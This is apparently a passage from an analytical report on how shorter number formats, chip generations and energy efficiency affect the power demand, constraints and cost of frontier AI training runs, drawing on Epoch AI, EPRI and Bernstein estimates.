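The choice of format changes the power needed by a factor of 3.6 at rated speeds, almost as much as the whole range of EPRI's forecast, but by a factor of only 1.4 at measured speeds. Software that brought FP4 closer to its rated speed could therefore affect power demand more than several years of ordinary hardware progress.

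A forecast that adds the gain from a new format to a historical efficiency trend may count part of the gain twice, because the trend may already include gains from earlier format changes. This is probably a small problem in the 2024 forecast. The forecast's growth rate of 28% a year is close to the 26% that Epoch AI found when it compared all GPUs in FP32, which excludes gains from format changes.

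The overlap is probably larger in EPRI's forecast. EPRI averages the 26% FP32 rate with a 40% rate for leading AI chips to get 33%, then adds the doubling from FP8 to reach 52%. The 40% rate already includes some past switches to shorter formats. Adding the same doubling to the FP32 rate alone gives 45%. Over five years, efficiency rises 8.1-fold at 52% but only 6.4-fold at 45%, so the run would need about 28% more power at the lower rate.

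Data on recent hardware support the lower rate of improvement for a fixed format. EPRI calculates that the B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, which is about two years older, so efficiency improved by 27% a year.

Both forecasts also assume that compute grows independently of efficiency, and that greater efficiency reduces the power it takes. EPRI points out that this may be wrong. A developer with a fixed amount of power could use FP8 to train a larger model instead of saving electricity. In that case, a shorter format would leave the power forecast unchanged and raise the compute forecast.

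### How 2026 capacity compares

A 5 GW site would hold about 1.7 million Blackwell chips, or 4.2 million H100 equivalents. No site was near that size in 2026. Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus as the largest in late May, with 760,000 H100 equivalents. It expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. A report on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November.

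With 1.1 million H100 equivalents at 40% utilization, a developer could perform 5.6 × 10²⁷ BF16 operations in 150 days. The reference run would take 27 days. The largest site planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100 equivalents, enough for 1.9 × 10²⁸ BF16 operations in 150 days.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold growth a year. The ratio of these rates suggests that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites grew about 43% a year. The comparison is rough because different sites may hold the two records, but the result is close to the 40% trend for leading chips.

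The total data center capacity of a whole company is closer to 5 GW. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. This capacity is spread over many sites, and the companies also need it for experiments and for serving customers.

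### The case that power is not the limit

When Epoch AI compared possible constraints in 2024, it expected power to limit training first, followed by the supply of chips. The table gives its ranges for the largest run each constraint would allow in 2030. The last column shows whether shorter number formats would raise that limit.

| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) | Effect of shorter formats |
|---|---|---|
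| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Raise it |
| Power across linked sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Raise it |
| Chip supply | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Raise it |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | None |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Little |

By December 2025, several Epoch AI researchers were arguing in the newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky gives the main reasons. Electricity costs much less than chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually pay extra to get power quickly. It can install gas turbines on site, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Solar panels could also supply some of the power, but they are less useful for continuous training because the batteries discharge after a few hours.

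Existing power plants could supply more data centers if the centers used less power at peak times. Ostrovsky reports that if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% this way, the US grid would have room for another 76 GW, several times EPRI's highest forecast for a single run. But pausing thousands of chips during training is technically difficult, and the practice is not yet widespread.

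The largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, so it could not supply a 10 GW run by itself. Developers could instead split the run across several sites connected by fiber-optic cable. In October 2025, Epoch AI described how a 10 GW run could use about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because training across long distances adds delays and requires more network capacity.

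The growth of AI data centers since 2024 supports the optimists. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that about 30 GW of US data center capacity would be available for AI in 2030. By the last quarter of 2025, AI data centers worldwide already had about 30 GW. If half of that was in the United States, as EPRI assumed, the country had about half of Epoch's 2030 estimate with more than four years left.

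### Evidence that power is scarce

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that data center developers can wait up to seven years for electricity in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. It also reports that large cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already have. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 GW of gas-fired capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028.

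*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble delivering it to them. If so, the bottleneck is connections and permits more than generation, and companies can avoid some of it by producing power on site.

CSIS cites xAI's gas generators in Memphis as evidence that the grid could not meet the company's needs in time, while Ostrovsky cites them as evidence that a company willing to pay can find another source of power. Both are right about that case, which suggests that a power shortage can delay a project and force it to use expensive or polluting generators without determining the largest possible run. The workaround may not scale easily, though, because a 5 GW site would need about 36 times the capacity of the site xAI powered in 122 days, and other developers would be competing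 for the same turbines.

The International Energy Agency also forecasts slower growth than the trend in training power. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year. If the world's AI capacity grew at the same rate, it would rise from 30 GW to about 90 GW. A 10 GW training run would then use one ninth of that capacity, which is plausible for a leading developer but leaves little room for the power demand of training runs to keep doubling every year.

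### Chips, data and latency

Chip supply may be a tighter constraint than power. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. At 40% utilization in BF16, together they would need about 290 days to perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, which would take more than nine years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the total chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that the two companies used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 80% within five years and could then grow no faster than the total. Quadrupling the total each year would require spending on AI chips and data centers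 to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers asked for still more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Training also competes with serving users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens from finished models is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

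Data could become a constraint even with plenty of chips and electricity. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the available data. After allowing for quality and repeated use, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. The 5 GW run in FP4 would need about 540 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter, which is above the low end of that range. Synthetic data could raise the limit, but producing it also takes compute.

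Latency limits training because each weight update must follow the previous one, and each forward and backward pass takes a minimum time because the layers run in sequence and the chips must exchange results. Processing more tokens per update reduces the number of updates, but beyond a certain batch size the extra tokens improve the model less and less. Shorter formats speed up the arithmetic and reduce the data that chips exchange, but they do not remove the delays in sending signals. With chips at the estimated CMOS limit, latency rather than power might therefore limit the size of the 5 GW run.

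### When energy per operation still matters

Energy per operation matters most to a developer who has a fixed power connection and can buy better chips. Replacing H100s with Rubin chips would give the site a rated FP4 capacity 11 to 14 times its previous BF16 capacity on the same power supply.

Energy efficiency also matters when new power takes longer to arrive than new chips. If a 5 GW connection takes five years and a 2.5 GW one takes two, a developer who doubles efficiency can start the same run three years earlier. Long waits for power in Northern Virginia make such delays a realistic concern, even if electricity is a small part of the total cost.

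If chips are the bottleneck, energy efficiency helps only when it comes with more speed. On NVIDIA's chips, a shorter format raises both operations per second and operations per joule, so it eases limits on both chip supply and power. Slow adiabatic circuits would save energy but require many more chips. Analog hardware could help with a chip shortage if manufacturers made it on older production lines that don't compete with leading processors, but it would still need digital circuits for the weight gradients.

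Power becomes harder to avoid as a constraint if training keeps growing after 2030. At the historical rate of 2.2-fold a year, a 10 GW run would grow to 1,300 GW, the entire generating capacity of the United States today, in about six years. That rate already accounts for normal hardware improvements, and an extra fourfold gain in efficiency would delay this by only about 21 months.

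## What cheaper arithmetic does to the cost of a training run

Hardware costs far more than electricity in a training run, so halving the energy per operation by itself cuts the total cost by much less than half. The saving depends on whether the chip also gets faster. A narrower number format usually lets the same chip perform more operations per second at the same power, which reduces both hardware and electricity costs. A device that uses less energy but performs no more operations per dollar of hardware reduces only the cost of electricity and of equipment sized by power, such as transformers and chillers.

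### The reference run at 2023 prices

Ho and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $30,000 and lasts five years, and that electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The chip then costs $6,000 a year. At 40% utilization in BF16, it performs about 1.25 × 10²² useful operations a year, so the reference run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 80,000 chip-years, which cost about $480 million. Electricity for the whole facility adds $120 million.

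The table compares two ways of halving the energy per operation.

| Change | Chips ($ million) | Electricity ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 120 | 600 | |
| Half the power at the same speed | 480 | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Twice the speed at the same power | 240 | 60 | 300 | 50% |

Switching the H100 from BF16 to FP8 would give the 50% saving if training sped up in line with the chip's ratings. The saving would be 24% with the 1.32-fold speedup that NVIDIA measured for FP8 on its B200.

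In this example, electricity costs a quarter as much as the chips. Ho and colleagues put the ratio at only 10% because they count just the 700 watts that the chip itself uses, which cost about $3,000 over five years. Chips use only 40% of the facility's power, so an H100's full share is about 1,750 watts, which cost about $7,700 over the same period. Both ratios leave out the price of servers, networking and buildings.

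A developer also spends much more in total than the final run costs. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for less than 25% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the reference run cost $600 million, such a developer would spend more than $2.4 billion on compute for research and development. Cheaper arithmetic would reduce the cost of experiments as well as the final run.

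### Adding the rest of the data center

The brokerage Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a data center filled with NVIDIA's Rubin chips costs $47.3 billion per gigawatt of total power, as 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Each rack costs about $9.1 million, including $4.0 million for its 72 Rubin chips, $3.2 million for memory and storage, and $1.3 million for networking. The next table spreads the purchase costs over six years, as Bernstein does, and adds a year of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

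| Item | Purchase cost ($ billion per GW) | Cost per year ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 32.3 | 5.4 | 61% |
| Buildings, power and cooling equipment | 15 | 2.5 | 29% |
| Electricity | | 0.9 | 10% |

Bernstein itself assumes a higher price of 15 cents per kWh, which raises electricity's share to 14%. Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $8.5 billion a year for a site with 1 GW of computing equipment using Blackwell chips. It assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kWh, an average load of 71% and a further 14% for cooling and power losses. Those inputs imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total.

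Electricity's share is smaller than the 20% in the 2023 example because these estimates count more of the hardware. The chips themselves cost about the same per gigawatt of facility power. H100s cost $17 billion, at $30,000 for every 1,750 watts, and Rubin chips with their high-bandwidth memory cost about $18 billion.

Uncertainty about hardware prices hardly changes electricity's share of the annual cost, which is still 9–11% if either of two other estimates replaces Bernstein's. Morgan Stanley puts a Rubin rack at $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. In October 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated the total cost of a 1 GW site at about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*.

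The assumed life of the equipment affects the annual cost much more than electricity does. In Epoch AI's model, that cost is about $13 billion if computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of about ten times the site's electricity bill.

### The reference run in each format

Bernstein's figures can also be used to price the reference run on newer chips. They imply that a gigawatt supports about 5,900 Blackwell racks, at a total capital cost of $40.5 billion, or 3,557 Rubin racks. The table combines these figures with NVIDIA's rated speeds for dense arithmetic and assumes 40% utilization in every format and 10% more operations in FP4.

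| Chip and format | Days on a 1 GW site | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, BF16 | 27 | 566 |
| Blackwell, FP8 | 14 | 283 |
| Blackwell, FP4 | 7 | 156 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 28 | 677 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 6 | 155 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 4 | 85 |

These totals include the servers, networks and buildings that the $600 million for H100s leaves out, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Replacing Blackwell with Rubin cuts the cost by about 45% in FP8 or FP4 but raises it by 20% in BF16. A Rubin rack costs more and draws more power than a Blackwell rack, and its BF16 speed has not risen enough to make up for that.

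Published price comparisons can hide this dependence on the format. 卜 lists a Rubin rack at 2,520 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, but its figure for a whole gigawatt uses the same speed and labels it sparse FP16. Dividing that speed among the rack's 72 chips gives 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the rate NVIDIA lists for training in FP4.

At the speedups NVIDIA measured on the B200, a Blackwell run would cost about $430 million in FP8 and $390 million in FP4. FP4 would then save 31% compared with BF16, instead of the 72% it would save at the rated speedups.

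*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in early tests running DeepSeek R1, an already trained language model, a Rubin rack delivered 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as a Blackwell rack and 5 times as much per dollar. Bernstein's figures imply that faster arithmetic would raise performance only 2.1 times per gigawatt and 1.8 times per dollar of capital, so other improvements must also have contributed.

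NVIDIA advertises that training on Rubin takes a quarter as many chips as training on Blackwell. According to Tom's Hardware, a Rubin rack costs nearly twice as much as a Blackwell Ultra rack. If NVIDIA's claim also holds against Blackwell Ultra, the rack cost of a training run would fall by about half.

### What an energy saving is worth on its own

Suppose a new chip uses half as much energy per operation as Rubin but costs the same and runs at the same speed. In Bernstein's breakdown, the lower electricity bill saves 5% of the total cost. A new site would also need only half as much power and cooling equipment. If the whole $15 billion for buildings and equipment fell by half too, the saving would be 19%. That is an upper estimate because some of that money pays for land and floor space.

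Buildings and power equipment last longer than servers, so they make up a smaller share of the annual cost than they would if they lasted only six years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that each gigawatt of server power requires $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of other capital. Epoch AI multiplies the purchase price by 0.24 for computing hardware and by 0.13 for facilities to get an annual cost that includes a return on the money invested. This gives $7.2 billion a year for hardware and $1.8 billion for facilities, plus about $0.6 billion for electricity. Halving the facility and electricity costs would save 13% of the total.

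These savings also determine the highest price at which the new chip would be worth buying. A developer building a new site would break even if the computing hardware cost 17% more by Epoch AI's figures, or 31% more by Bernstein's. A developer whose site already has its power equipment would save only on electricity, and would break even if the hardware cost 4–8% more.

Analog hardware can reduce training energy at most threefold if weight gradients are still computed digitally. If analog hardware cost as much per operation as digital hardware, a threefold reduction would lower the cost of a run by 17–26%. In simulations, however, small analog models needed about 1.8 times as many operations to match digital ones. A run with that many extra operations would need more hardware and cost 34–50% more than a digital one, despite using less energy. To lower the cost of a run, analog chips would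 therefore also have to be substantially cheaper per operation.

Slow reversible circuits have a more extreme version of the same problem. A chip that cost as much as an H100 but ran at a tenth of the speed would raise the chip cost of the reference run from $480 million to $4.8 billion. Even if it used no electricity, it would save only $120 million in electricity costs.

### The lowest cost that energy allows

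If hardware were free, a developer would still have to pay for electricity. The lowest possible cost per operation is then

price per joule ÷ operations per joule

At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a joule costs about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ dollars. The table gives the cost of the chips' electricity for 10³⁰ operations, a thousand times as many as in the reference run, assuming the chips always run at their rated peak.

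| Hardware and format | Operations per joule | Electricity for 10³⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | $20 billion |
| Blackwell, FP4 | 8.3 × 10¹² | $3.3 billion |
| Rubin, FP4 | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | $1.5–1.9 billion |
| Estimated CMOS limit, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | $6 million |

The CMOS limit is uncertain by a factor of five, so the cost in the last row could be anywhere from about $1 million to $30 million. The central estimate rises to $37 million at 40% utilization with the rest of the facility included.

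Free chips would still need a building, cooling and a power connection. At $15 billion per gigawatt and Epoch AI's factor of 0.13, these cost about $0.22 per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the price of the electricity. Including them raises the cost of 10³⁰ operations at the CMOS limit to about $120 million.

Ho and colleagues point out that the energy limit caps the number of operations a fixed budget can buy, however cheap hardware becomes. They think it could eventually make training runs beyond some size infeasible. On the assumptions above, $1 billion would buy at most 8.5 × 10³⁰ 4-bit operations, 8,500 times as many as the reference run uses. A budget of that size is not unusual for a leading developer, so for now the energy limit rules out only runs far larger than anyone has attempted.

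Today's costs are well above the floor because about 90% of the money goes to hardware and buildings. If energy efficiency stayed the same, the capital cost per operation would have to fall ninefold before electricity made up half the total cost.

It is unclear whether electricity's share of the cost is growing. In Epoch AI's 2023 data on FP32 arithmetic, operations per dollar of hardware doubled every 2.1 years, while operations per joule doubled every 3.0 years. At those rates, electricity costs would equal capital costs in about 22 years. More recent figures for leading AI chips show cost-effectiveness improving by 30% a year and energy efficiency by 40%, rates at which electricity would become a smaller part of the cost. The samples and number formats differ, so neither comparison is a reliable forecast.

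Lower markups could bring costs closer to the floor without any new technology. Ho and colleagues note that the electricity a chip uses is starting to cost about as much as manufacturing the chip, before the producer's markup. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which describes an earlier Bernstein analysis, supports this. The foundry that makes the processors for a Blackwell site receives about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5–3% of the capital cost, while five years of electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour costs about $4.4 billion. But the foundry's bill excludes memory, networking and many other expenses, so selling the chips at cost would not make the site nearly free.

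The same analysis finds that buying custom chips from suppliers with margins of around 50% would let developers buy almost 19% more racks with the same capital, but would raise electricity's share of the cost by only one or two percentage points. That share would also rise if developers kept chips in service for longer, which would spread the purchase price over more years, or if they used expensive on-site generation. The floor would matter most if energy efficiency stopped improving while hardware continued to get cheaper.

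### How much of the price trend comes from shorter formats

The 2.1-year doubling time for FP32 (uncertainty range 1.6 to 2.9 years) means that operations per dollar grew 39% a year. This figure compares chips in a single format, so it excludes the direct gain from using fewer bits. Epoch AI later reported that raw operations per second grew by around 20% a year, and that shorter formats and tensor cores provided further gains in chip speed.

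The number format can change which of two graphics cards offers more operations per dollar. In the 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, offered the most FP32 operations per dollar. With INT4 arithmetic, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the AMD card.

Comparing the H100 with Rubin gives a rough idea of how much the move to shorter formats has recently contributed. The table uses $30,000 for the H100 and about $70,000 for a Rubin chip with its memory, at Bernstein's prices. The annual rates assume four years between the two chips.

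| Format on the H100 | Format on Rubin | Gain in operations per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 1.7 | 15% |
| FP8 | FP8 | 3.8 | 39% |
| BF16 | FP4 | 15 | 97% |

Of the 15-fold gain, a factor of 8.75 comes from changing formats on Rubin and only 1.7 from cheaper BF16 arithmetic. The recent rise in memory prices makes the fixed-format gains somewhat smaller. Bernstein expects high-bandwidth memory to cost about $53 per gigabyte when Rubin ships in volume in 2027, up from $16.6 in mid-2026. At the mid-2026 price, the BF16 gain would be twofold.

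Shorter formats cannot provide such gains for much longer. If halving the bits kept doubling the speed, going from 4 bits to 1 would offer at most a fourfold gain, equal to about four years of progress at 39% a year. That estimate is optimistic because each operation contributes less to training with fewer bits, and NVFP4's scale factors would take up a fifth of the storage for 2-bit numbers. Once developers settle on the shortest practical format, growth in operations per dollar should fall back to the fixed-format rate.

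### When developers spend the savings on larger runs

A common reply to any forecast of cheaper training is that developers will use the savings to train larger models. Economists call this a rebound effect, and its size depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the number of operations developers buy is proportional to

price^(−ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand. Total spending is then proportional to price^(1 − ε). If the price per operation halves and ε is 0.5, developers buy 41% more operations and spend 29% less. If ε is 1, they buy twice as many and spend the same. If ε is 2, they buy four times as many and their spending doubles. The reply is therefore correct if ε is at least 1.

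Recent history is consistent with a high elasticity. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improved by roughly 40% a year, yet the power required to train frontier models doubled each year. Bernstein also cites signs of unmet demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, and the company said it had turned away some customers because it lacked computing capacity. A developer in that position would probably use any extra operations immediately.

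According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the cost-effectiveness of leading chips has improved by only 30% a year. Spending on training must therefore have grown about three- to fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for less than a fifth of the growth in compute, and higher spending for the rest. These trends do not show that cheaper operations caused the growth, because investors may have provided the money as models became more useful, which would have raised spending even at a constant price per operation. If spending stopped growing, training compute would grow by only about 30% a year.

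A developer with a fixed budget can afford little extra training by saving energy alone. At 2023 prices, halving the energy without increasing speed would let the developer afford a run only 11% larger, while doubling the speed at the same power would allow a run twice as large.

The reply also concerns total spending by leading developers, not the price of a run of fixed size. By the estimates above, 10²⁷ operations cost $566 million on Blackwell in BF16 and $85 million on Rubin in FP4. Even if the largest developers spend all their savings on bigger models, a smaller company can afford a run that only they could afford a few years earlier.
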